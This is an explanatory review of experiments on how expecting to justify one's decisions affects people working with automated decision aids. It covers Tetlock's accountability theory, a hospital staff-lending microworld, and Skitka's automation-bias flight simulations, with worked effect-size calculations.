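# How having to justify decisions changes the way people work with automated decision aids

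## What accountability means and how experimenters create it

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to someone else. Researchers have run experiments on it since the early 1970s, at first with negotiators, and Aleksovska et al. (2019) counted 266 such experiments up to 2016. Experiments on accountability and automation are much scarcer. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, could find only two published ones, and ran another at Arizona State University.

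In that experiment, students play a computer game in which the student and a computer agent each run a small hospital and can lend each other staff. Some students read in their training slides that a subject-matter expert will interview them at the end so that they can justify their strategies. The others play the same game with the same agent, but their slides don't include that line. Nobody tells the first group how they should play, and they don't know what the expert would like to hear. If they play differently, on average, from the second group, the prospect of explaining themselves has probably changed what they do.

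### Accountability, responsibility and blame

*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on organisations, uses a stricter definition. A person is accountable if she expects that an audience she cares about may evaluate her, that she may have to explain herself, and that some reward or sanction depends on the evaluation. The evaluation need never happen. Accountability in this sense is a state of mind, so two people under the same formal rule can feel accountable to different degrees. The hospital game fits this definition only loosely, because the students received a course credit for taking part and the only apparent sanction was looking foolish in front of an expert.

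Accountability means expecting to have to explain one's decisions to someone. Most jobs combine it with responsibility, being watched, being paid for results and being blamed, but it can occur without any of them. Suppose a scheduling program proposes a staff rota for a hospital ward. The clerk who must fill the rota has responsibility, which is an obligation for a task or outcome, even if nobody ever asks how she does it. A trainee who fills a practice rota while a colleague looks on is being watched, but he has no duty to the ward and nobody wants his reasons. A volunteer who gets a fee for every shift she fills is being paid for results. A nurse who was on holiday when the rota collapsed, and whose colleagues fault him without wanting to hear his side, is being blamed. Now suppose a porter helps with the rota for one evening, alone and unpaid. The task is not hers, nothing has gone wrong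 and nobody is cross with her, but she is accountable because she knows the ward manager will ask her in the morning why she chose the people she chose.

Researchers do not always use "accountability" to mean having to justify a decision. *The social context of accountability*, an experiment on people who rate others' performance, led some raters to expect feedback on how they justified their ratings and others to expect a reward for the quality of their ratings. It calls both of these accountability, although only the first group had to explain anything.

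### The choices an experimenter makes

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, call the terms on which a person has to answer for herself accountability "ground rules". An experimenter has to set each of these terms, and the results depend on them.

| The experimenter decides | Alternatives | Wilkins's choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must justify | How she decided (process) or how the decision turned out (outcome) | Process: her strategies |
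| When she learns of it | Before or after deciding | Before, during training |
| What she knows of the audience's views | Known or unknown | Unknown |
| Who the audience is | Someone she accepts as a judge, or someone she does not | An unseen expert |
| Whether the interview takes place | Held, or only announced | Announced; the procedure includes no interview |
| What the comparison group hears | Nothing, a promise of anonymity, or a reason to think there is no record | A story that the computer was not saving data |

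Researchers have argued most about the contrast between process and outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) defines pure process accountability as answering for one's efforts, with little regard to results, and pure outcome accountability as answering for results, with little regard to method. Most organisations mix the two. Laboratory results tend to favour process accountability, but Patil and colleagues doubt that the comparison has been fair. Experimenters usually told the process group that an interviewer would ask how they had reached their decisions, which participants may well have taken as a sign of interest in them. People in the outcome group often met nobody and just got a bonus for good results. The process group also seldom knew what the evaluator regarded as a good procedure, whereas an employee can usually point to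 a rulebook. Some of the advantage of process accountability may therefore come from polite treatment or from vagueness about the standard.

Timing matters because a person who first hears about the review after deciding can no longer change her mind, only defend what she did. Knowledge of the audience matters because a person who knows what the interviewer wants to hear can say it without thinking much. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose experiments shaped this field, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. Wilkins objects that this is rare outside the laboratory, since employees generally have a fair idea of what their managers think.

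Respect for the audience is hard to separate from obedience. In the earlier automation experiments, as Wilkins describes them, the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed nearby. Participants may have worked harder because someone important was in the room, whether or not they were preparing to explain their decisions. Wilkins therefore mentioned the authority figure only in a line on a slide and played an uninformed assistant himself.

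An announced interview can affect participants even if it never takes place, because the experimenter finishes measuring before it would begin. Wilkins's participants filled in three questionnaires, were told they were done and went home. The method takes little effort, but it works only if participants believe the announcement, and students who take the same courses can warn one another that no expert ever turns up. It also doesn't show how people respond to monthly reviews. Wilkins points out that nobody had measured how long the effect of such an announcement lasts.

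Experimenters also vary how they demand a justification. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, an experiment with 247 students, the accountable participants had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing. Small changes in wording may matter as much as the medium. Patil and colleagues note that telling people to defend their views sounds like a prosecution, while asking them to help the researchers understand those views sounds like curiosity, and that a word or two can turn a polite request into a requirement.

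Comparison groups deserve more attention than they get. *Sober Second Thought* (Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, 1998) compared accountable participants with anonymous ones. Wilkins told his comparison group that a hard drive had failed and the computer was not collecting data, and he left an unplugged drive beside it to make the story believable. One group therefore expected an interview, while the other believed that no record of its play would survive. Any difference between them could come from accountability, the sense of being recorded, or both. A third group, with neither the interview slide nor the hard-drive story, would have helped separate these effects.

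### Watching a machine and trading with one

A decision aid gives a person alerts, recommendations or predictions but leaves the action or decision to them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple one. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges, and an automated monitor announced when a gauge had entered its red zone and which button to press. The experimenters told participants that the gauges were always right but the monitor was sometimes wrong.

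Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A participant makes an omission error when a gauge turns red, the monitor gives no alert, and she misses the problem. She makes a commission error when the monitor calls for a reset and she presses the button even though the gauges show nothing wrong. Skitka's group included six opportunities for each error among 100 events, so that the aid was right often enough to be worth using. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a related problem called automation complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices.

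For the gauges, the participant in Skitka's simulation has a role that engineers call supervisory control, which means she watches the automation and steps in when it fails. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes the same role in the war in Iraq, where operators of the American Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. The system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three pilots. Cummings worries that people in this position come to feel that the machine is in charge and stop regarding the decision as theirs. Expecting an interview might counteract this, because the participant would have to explain to an examiner why she followed the computer when the gauges showed otherwise.

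In lateral control, the person and the machine work side by side, each with its own tasks and resources. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) uses the term for a task like the hospital game, while Wilkins's thesis calls it interactive control. In the game, the student and the agent each decide whether to lend the other a nurse, and the student does not check the agent's work.

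Having to justify decisions may affect people differently in these two arrangements. A supervisor of gauges can find the correct answer by looking. If accountability makes her look more often, her performance should improve, at least until the extra checking takes too much time from her other work. A student deciding whether to lend a nurse has no such answer to look up. The loan takes a nurse from her own hospital now, helps the agent's hospital, and may or may not be reciprocated later. Thinking more carefully does not settle how much weight the agent's patients should have. She can ask herself which choice would sound better in the interview, and generosity may be easier to defend than hoarding, even where it does nothing for the two hospitals taken together. Accountability could therefore change what she is trying to achieve, as well as how hard she tries. This is conjecture, but it affects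 how to measure success. In lateral control, a researcher needs the person's score, the machine's score and their sum, the joint score, because one can rise while another falls.

### Microworlds, checks and effect sizes

The hospital game is a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a changing task. Researchers use microworlds to study decisions in the laboratory. Students can learn the game in minutes, the computer records what they do, and every participant faces the same conditions. The trade-off is less realism, since no patient suffers if a student plays badly. Wilkins suspects that a visible score kept even his comparison group trying hard.

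A manipulation check measures whether participants experienced the condition the experimenter meant to create. Skitka's group, for example, asked the 40 people who had worked with the monitor how reliable it was. Three called it 100 percent reliable, despite the warning. The researchers kept them in the analysis because all three gave figures above zero when asked how often the monitor had failed.

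Manipulation checks matter more when the condition is a state of mind. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a flight simulation and found no significant effect on their performance. They then looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt, regardless of their assigned group. This is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the assigned groups, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and fly more carefully.

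Wilkins checked his manipulation by asking students how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. He reasoned that students who felt accountable would have kept better track of what they were doing. But it seems about as likely that students who expected to face an expert would feel less prepared than those who expected nobody. León and colleagues report no difference between their groups on this measure, which is hard to interpret. Asking students whether they had expected an interview would have been a more direct test.

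Once two groups have played, the researcher needs a way to express how far apart they are. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here M₁ and M₂ are the means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations (the typical spread of individual scores around each mean), and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. In an invented experiment with 20 people in each group, the accountable group checks 30 gauges on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the comparison group checks 27, with a standard deviation of 7. The pooled standard deviation is √[(19 × 25 + 19 × 49) / 38] = √37, or about 6.1, and *d* is 3 / 6.1, or about 0.49. By common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d*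 of 0.49 means that about 69 percent of the accountable group score above the comparison group's average.

A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually compute it at 95 percent, which means that if they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. In the invented experiment, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 6.9 gauges, so the data are as compatible with no effect as with a difference of six gauges. In terms of *d*, the range is roughly −0.1 to 1.1. With 80 people in each group and the same means and standard deviations, *d* would still be 0.49, but the interval for the difference would shrink to between 1.1 and 4.9 gauges. When a small experiment finds "no significant difference", it has often failed to measure the difference precisely.

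The value of *d* also rises when scores vary less, because its denominator is the standard deviation. Students of similar age who play an identical game tend to have similar scores, so the same three extra gauges would yield a smaller *d* among control-room staff of mixed age and experience.

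## Why the expectation of justifying oneself changes decisions

The students in the hospital game learn before they start that an expert will interview them, and they don't know what the expert thinks about lending nurses. According to the theory Philip Tetlock developed in the 1980s, those two details largely determine how expecting the interview affects them. If they knew the expert's opinion, or had already committed to a strategy, he would expect them to respond quite differently.

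Tetlock assumes that people like to decide quickly and with little effort. Someone who must justify a decision also wants the other person's approval, so she looks for the easiest way to get it. Suppose a hospital manager is going to ask a ward clerk whether she wants a new rota program, and why. If she has not yet taken a position and knows that the manager likes the program, she can decide that she likes it too, without weighing its merits. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know his view, she has to anticipate criticism from either side and prepare replies, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. But if she praised the program to the whole ward last month, changing her mind now would make her look weak, so she will spend most of her effort on defensive bolstering, or finding reasons why she was right.

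These responses can overlap. A clerk who is unsure of the manager's view may guess what it is, lean towards it and still prepare for objections.

### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) looked for all three responses in 325 students. The students gave their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The researchers told some students that their answers would be confidential and untraceable. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person, while others knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. In each group, some students wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on the attitude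 scales, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

Two coders then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A student who wrote that capital punishment is barbaric, and that she could not understand why anyone disagreed, scored 1. A student who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a student had to explain how the considerations fit together, for instance by saying when one should outweigh another.

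| Whom the student expected to face | Complexity, thoughts before position | Complexity, thoughts after position | Attitude, thoughts before position | Attitude, thoughts after position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The students who had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience wrote the most complex thoughts. The test statistic for the comparison with students who expected no audience corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9 if the two groups were equally large, which is a large effect by the usual convention. Even so, their complexity score of 2.05 is below the level at which someone clearly recognises two sides of a question. Students who knew their audience shifted their attitudes towards the audience's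 views, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher scores are more liberal. Among students who had already taken a position, those who expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts than those who did not.

Some of the results did not fit the theory. Students who marked their position straight away did not shift towards the audience's view, though they should have if people conform to a known audience without thinking. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the students who did shift had tried to see the issue from the other person's side, which takes some effort. The researchers had also expected that taking a position would simplify anyone's thinking, even in private, but it did not (1.64 against 1.56). It did so only when students expected to have to defend the position.

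In the bolstering experiment, all the accountable students knew from the beginning that they would have to justify themselves, so the result does not show what happens when people first hear of a review after they have decided. They would presumably bolster then too. The accountable students also signed their names and expected to be tape-recorded, while the comparison group was anonymous. As in Wilkins's story about the broken hard drive, some of the difference may come from being identifiable.

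A student playing the hospital game makes many decisions in a row. When the agent first asks for a nurse, she has no record to defend and doesn't know the examiner's views, so she should think self-critically. By the tenth request she has a record, and the examiner will presumably ask about all of it, so she may have shifted from questioning her own judgment to defending her earlier decisions. The theory does not predict how quickly this shift should happen.

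### When thinking harder helps

Lerner and Tetlock organised their 1999 review partly around when accountability weakens people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. It weakens them only under narrow conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to justify their decisions, and to respect their audience without knowing its views. Tetlock told The Atlantic that they also need to feel free of pressure to justify what they have already said or done. It also seems to help if the audience asks about their reasoning more than their results.

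Several experiments that met these conditions found better judgment. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) recounts one in which accountable participants in a legal decision task remembered more of the evidence and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read first. In another experiment, accountable participants predicted more accurately how people had answered a personality test, and judged their own accuracy more realistically.

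But in each of these tasks, people typically went wrong by thinking too little. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would do harm in a task where people go wrong by using too much information. They told 160 undergraduates about a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grade average. Anyone who found the information useless could give the university average of about 3.0. Some participants heard only how long Robert studied. Others also heard facts that at least 80 percent of an earlier group of students had called worthless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. The accountable participants expected a taped interview about the kinds of information people use, while the rest were promised confidentiality.

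Given only the study hours, accountable participants predicted grades 0.62 points from the average and the others predicted grades 0.58 points from it, so accountability made almost no difference. Adding irrelevant facts moved both groups' predictions towards the average, but the accountable group's moved much further, ending up 0.11 points away, compared with 0.32 for the other group. A second task, which also mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, asked how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, and the results were much the same.

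When Tetlock and Boettger gave some participants further relevant facts that all pointed in the same direction, such as that the diligent Robert also found his courses extremely interesting, the accountable ones made more extreme predictions than the unaccountable ones (0.78 against 0.67). This suggests that accountable people don't simply avoid extreme predictions because these are harder to defend. What they wrote down supports the idea that they were trying too hard. One participant took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. Accountable people used more of the information without getting better at telling which of it mattered.

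This may not have been much of a mistake, because in ordinary conversation people do not mention tennis unless it bears on the subject. Participants may have assumed the same of the experimenter, even though they heard that the information might be useless. But people who work with automated systems often face screens where nobody has chosen the readings to be helpful and most of them have no bearing on the decision.

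Accountability can do a different kind of harm when people know what their audience wants. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from several agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. Accountability can also do harm when people are committed to a past decision. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

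### Explaining the method or answering for the result

In laboratory experiments, process accountability mostly works better than outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues list experiments in which people who had to justify how they decided were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that a person who will answer for results can do everything right and still get into trouble through bad luck, and the stress of this may make her thinking rigid. If she only has to show that her method was sound, she has some protection. Another explanation is that asking her for good results gives her no guidance on how to achieve them, whereas asking for her reasons directs her attention to how she is deciding.

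There are counter-examples. De Langhe and colleagues found that outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks in which people had to judge a whole pattern of information. Slaughter and colleagues found that having to justify a procedure could make people more easily swayed by a decoy, a poor option that makes a similar but better one look more attractive. Arkes and colleagues gave people a formula for a prediction task, and those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to stick to it. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. It may, but people who look for a better method may not find one. Those who abandon a good formula will usually do worse, as will those who override a good decision aid.

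Patil and colleagues' doubts about whether these comparisons are fair look more serious given Tetlock's theory. The outcome group often knew the standard, such as agreement with a statistical model. The process group had to guess the standard, so it faced an audience with unknown views, which is the condition that makes people criticise their own reasoning.

If an organisation has published its procedures, an employee who will have to justify her method can follow them without thinking, even when they are bad. Critics of process accountability have long complained that it degenerates into ritual, with staff excusing poor results by saying they followed best practice. The experiments support asking people to explain their reasoning to an interested listener who has not revealed a preference. They provide much less evidence about checking whether people followed the rules. Whether either practice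 helps people use an AI system's advice better has to be tested separately.

### A mixed record

Aleksovska and colleagues screened 6,559 records and collected 266 experiments from 211 studies. The participants are as varied as auditors who judge the risk of fraud, negotiators who bargain for a group, police officers who face riots, and football players aged 10 to 12 who assess one another. Being accountable is unlikely to affect all of these people in the same way.

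Having to justify oneself does not always improve decisions. An experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo is part of the evidence that process accountability makes people more attentive when they judge others. But Hall and colleagues' catalogue of accountability's harms includes two other experiments: Gordon and colleagues linked accountability to more stereotyping by age, and Klimoski and Inks linked it to flawed performance evaluations. Intelligence agencies hear calls for more accountability after every failure, and Tetlock and Mellers caution in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that it is "no panacea".

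Counting the successes and failures would not reveal much, though, because researchers choose their tasks with a result in mind. Tetlock and Boettger, for example, looked for a bias that careful thought would make worse. If half of all experiments found harm, it would not follow that accountability does harm in half of all workplaces. Journals also tend to prefer experiments that find an effect, so the published record probably contains too few cases in which accountability made no difference. It seems more useful to ask what an accountable person thinks her audience wants, and whether more effort is likely to improve the decision.

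### Sharing with other people

The prediction experiments had a correct answer, or at least a defensible standard. When people divide something between themselves and others, there is often neither, and accountability may work mainly through people's ideas about what others will find acceptable.

Hall and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson, on helping when needs exceed resources, as evidence that accountability can lead people to waste what they have. Patil and colleagues class it as outcome accountability, because the helpers were judged by the recipients' reactions. Such a standard might cause waste. Suppose six families each need £100 for a deposit and a helper has £300. She could house three of them. But if she has to face all six, she may prefer to give each family £50 because that is easy to defend to everyone, even though none of them could then pay the deposit.

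The best evidence on how people justify their own share comes from a Leiden doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in social dilemmas* (De Kwaadsteniet, 2007), which used a game in which five people could each take coins from a common pool. If together they asked for more than it contained, everyone got nothing. Thirty-nine students first rated how well they could justify taking 50, 100 or 150 coins. When the pool contained exactly 500 coins, they found an equal share of 100 the easiest to justify, rating it 6.27 out of 7, against 5.42 for 50 coins and 2.92 for 150. When the pool might contain anything from 100 to 900 coins, there was no obvious equal share, and they found 50 coins the easiest to justify (6.00), ahead of 100 (4.54).

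In the main experiment, 110 students decided how many coins to take from a shared pool, and some of them expected to justify the amount to the rest of their group. When the pool was known to hold 500 coins, the accountable students took 102 on average and the others 121. The standard deviation differed even more, at 30 coins against 79, because students could work out the equal share and most of the accountable ones took close to it. When the pool was very uncertain, students couldn't work out the equal share. The accountable students still took less, 106 coins on average against 157, but they differed widely among themselves. When the pool lay between 400 and 600 coins, accountable students also took less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

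This made groups less likely to overdraw the pool. De Kwaadsteniet simulated many five-person groups by drawing participants at random. Groups of unaccountable students overdrew the known pool about 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for groups of accountable students. With the very uncertain pool, the figures were 75 and 51 percent.

There is little sign that the accountable students reached these decisions by thinking harder. In a pilot, 48 people imagined playing the game. Those who imagined having to justify themselves said they would be less focused on their own earnings, but only negligibly more thorough. This is not conclusive, because both groups rated their thoroughness close to 6 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. It does fit the acceptability heuristic, since the students could easily guess the wishes of an audience that would lose money if someone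 was greedy.

The accountable students also gave lower estimates of how many coins the very uncertain pool contained, averaging 404 against 564 for the others, when the expected number was 500. They may have taken less because they thought there was less, or they may have decided on a modest amount and then chosen an estimate to match it. The data are compatible with both explanations. If the second is right, having to justify a decision can change what people report about the facts as well as what they do.

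### Answering to one's own side

In the Leiden game, the people who would hear the justification also stood to lose from selfishness. Accountability can have the opposite effect if the audience benefits from selfishness. Negotiators who have to justify a deal to the people they represent tend to make fewer concessions, probably because they want to look tough.

In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Wildschut and colleagues (2015) tested this with 236 female students, who played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Some students played for themselves. Others belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings, and played against a member of another group. In the accountable condition, the experimenters told players they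 would later meet the two people seated on their own side of the laboratory to discuss their decisions.

Players who represented a group chose to compete 50 percent of the time when they expected this meeting and 26 percent of the time when they did not. Individual players did so 14 and 17 percent of the time, so accountability made no detectable difference for them. Group members were also much more likely to believe that their side wanted them to compete. This belief predicted their choices clearly only when they were accountable, so the players seem to have done what they thought their audience would approve of.

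The evidence is limited. The crucial difference between groups and individuals was only just significant in the main analysis (p = 0.041) and was not significant in an alternative one (p = 0.085). The test statistics also imply 137 pairs of players, but 236 people can form at most 118, so there is probably a misprint. The result agrees with earlier experiments on groups but may not hold everywhere. Wildschut and colleagues mention work by Gelfand and Realo in which accountability made negotiators more competitive if they had an individualistic outlook and more cooperative if they had a collectivist one.

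### Being seen is not the same as explaining

People can also share effort. Sonntag and Zizzo (2018), in *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, followed 180 participants in teams of four on nine working days over three weeks. Each person could complete up to 20 small coding tasks a day online, and the team split the proceeds equally. Everyone saw a daily count for each team member, but half the time the computer replaced a person's true count with a random number. In some teams, members learned which of the previous day's counts were genuine. In others they did not, and in the rest anyone could pay a penny to find out.

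Sonntag and Zizzo call the teams with full information, where everyone could see who was slacking, highly accountable. But nobody in these teams had to explain anything, so in the terms of the Leiden and Southampton experiments they were visible to their colleagues but not accountable to them. This visibility did not make them work harder. They completed an average of 5.0 tasks a day, compared with 6.5 in the teams without the information and 8.3 in the teams that could buy it. Effort declined in all the teams, but about twice as fast in the fully informed ones, whose members were down to 3.0 tasks a day by the last three days.

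The likely reason is that many people will do their part only as long as others do. Once they knew that a colleague had done very little, they cut back as well. In the teams where the information cost a penny, members bought it only 7 times out of 540, so they seldom had proof of slacking. Sonntag and Zizzo suggest that members of these teams worked harder because a colleague might look, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Whether these teams outperformed the ones without information depends on the statistical analysis, but the gap between them and the fully informed teams is more secure.

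### Three predictions for a machine partner

A computer agent has no clear counterpart in these experiments. It is not part of the audience, and it is unclear whether people regard it as a teammate, a rival or a piece of equipment. Tetlock's theory doesn't predict how an accountable student will treat the agent, because a student who doesn't know the examiner's views should prepare for objections both to lending a nurse and to refusing. Whether she tends to lend or refuse will depend on what she guesses the examiner approves of.

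She may share more. If she expects the examiner to value cooperation and cannot work out what a fair number of loans would be, she is in a similar position to the Leiden students with the uncertain pool, who took less for themselves. In the hospital game, taking less would mean keeping fewer nurses and lending more. The average number of loans should then rise, though students would still differ a good deal from one another.

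If the game makes an even division easy to see, an accountable student may share equally. Students who would otherwise have hoarded would then lend more, and those who would have given too much away would lend less, so the average might hardly change. A researcher who compared only the averages could conclude that accountability had no effect, even though it had drawn nearly everyone towards the same behaviour.

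She may instead favour her own hospital. If she sees the agent's hospital as the other team, and thinks the examiner wants to know how well she ran hers, she will expect to have to justify every nurse she lends. This prediction seems the weakest of the three, at least for Wilkins's students, because the examiner gains nothing from either hospital's success, whereas the players in Wildschut and colleagues' experiment answered to people who would share their winnings. It is more plausible for an employee who answers to the head of her own department.

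The agent's behaviour could affect people's decisions as much as what they think the examiner wants. If people treat a machine that never lends anything as they treat a lazy colleague, they may stop lending to it whether or not they expect an interview. To isolate the effect of accountability, an experimenter therefore has to keep the agent's behaviour the same for everyone.

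## Experiments in which people monitor an automated aid

People who watch gauges can look up the right answer, unlike people who decide whether to lend a nurse. Accountability should therefore help gauge watchers if it makes them check more. How much it can help depends on how badly people perform with an automated monitor when nobody will question them.

### What an imperfect aid costs and saves

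Skitka measured this with 80 students, half of whom had the monitor. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. If they did nothing for ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and they had missed the event. Both groups faced the same 100 events, including six that the monitor failed to report and six on which it gave a wrong instruction.

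Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18, F(1, 62) = 44.32. Dividing the difference by the estimated within-group standard deviation (1.51, the square root of the mean squared error of 2.28) gives a Cohen's *d* of about 1.5, which is a very large effect. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

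Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented such results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but the students with the monitor got more right overall.

| Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that it did not report | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
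| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka gives the totals and the scores on the 88 events. The other rows are calculated from the error counts and, for students without the monitor, by subtraction. The six events the monitor did not report look easier than the 88, probably because any response to them counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. In the discussion, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these six as 65 percent, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59 percent.

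The monitor's advantage was about *d* = 1.2 on the 88 events and *d* = 0.5 on all 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 0.5 to 9.4 events, so the monitor probably helped, but perhaps only slightly.

Whether the monitor was worth having depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. It prevented about 11 mistakes on the 88 events where it worked and caused about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake caused by the monitor does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as an ordinary slip, the students would have been better off without it. This is quite possible in a real cockpit, where the event that the computer fails to report may be an engine fire. If the monitor had failed on about 20 percent of events instead of 12 percent, and the students had responded to each failure in the same way, it would have caused as many mistakes as it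 prevented. In practice, people would probably rely less on a monitor that failed so often.

To find out whether accountability improves performance, a researcher needs to know how people did on the events that the monitor handled correctly, as well as how many omission and commission errors they made. Suppose a student who expects an interview decides to ignore the monitor. She makes no automation errors, but if she performs like the students who never had it, she gets about 84 events right, five fewer than the average student who used it. Another student acts on the monitor's prompts, but checks the gauges before pressing anything and also when there is no prompt. If checking doesn't worsen her performance in other ways, she could get about 95 right. A researcher who counted only omission and commission errors would see no difference between these two students.

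### Why people follow a monitor they don't quite trust

The students followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions even though they knew that the gauges were always right. They guessed on average that the monitor reported 81 percent of events, when it actually reported 94 percent, so their errors did not come from overestimating it.

Skitka asked the students whether the monitor had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) and missed more unreported events (0.44). This gives some reason to hope that accountability would help, since someone who has to explain why she pressed a button can't so easily leave the decision to the monitor. But the students answered these questions after the flights, and some may have chosen answers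 that made sense of what they had just done.

Skitka seems to describe another correlation backwards. The figures in her table suggest that students who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer errors, but she writes that those who considered it most reliable made the fewest. The pattern in the table makes more sense, if only because students who caught the monitor failing knew that it had failed.

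A student could make a commission error without looking at the gauges, or she could look at them and believe the monitor anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. In the story, the flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed it.

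Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look. This is plausible, but the students who imagined being pilots had an easy task. They read both indications in the text, along with the reliability of each, and had nothing else to attend to. The students also varied around the average. The most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so some leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

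Skitka tested whether telling people to check the monitor's instructions would make them more likely to do so. The 144 students in the experiment flew the simulation alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could check the instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors were and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

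Neither the on-screen reminder nor a second student acting as co-pilot made a detectable difference. The co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 among those told that they must check. If the groups were equally large, the difference between the error training and the ordinary training corresponds to a *d* of about 0.75. The error training did not reduce omission errors.

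The reported test statistic for the training, F = 12.80, doesn't fit these means and standard deviations. If the groups were equal in size, it should be nearer 3.8. That would still be statistically significant, but the only clearly significant difference would be between the error training and the ordinary training.

These results make it harder to argue that accountability works only by reminding people to check, because students who knew they had to check still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. People who expect an interview have an additional reason to check, because they may have to admit it if they didn't. The co-pilot result also suggests that another person's presence has little effect by itself. It doesn't rule out Wilkins's worry about authority figures, though, because the other person was a fellow student doing multiplication, who had little authority.

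### Answering for accuracy, speed or tracking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) ran one of the two experiments Wilkins found in his literature search. They used the same kind of simulated flight, again with students, but varied what the students were accountable for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Students who were accountable for other parts of the task, such as the tracking or their response speed, did not show the same improvement.

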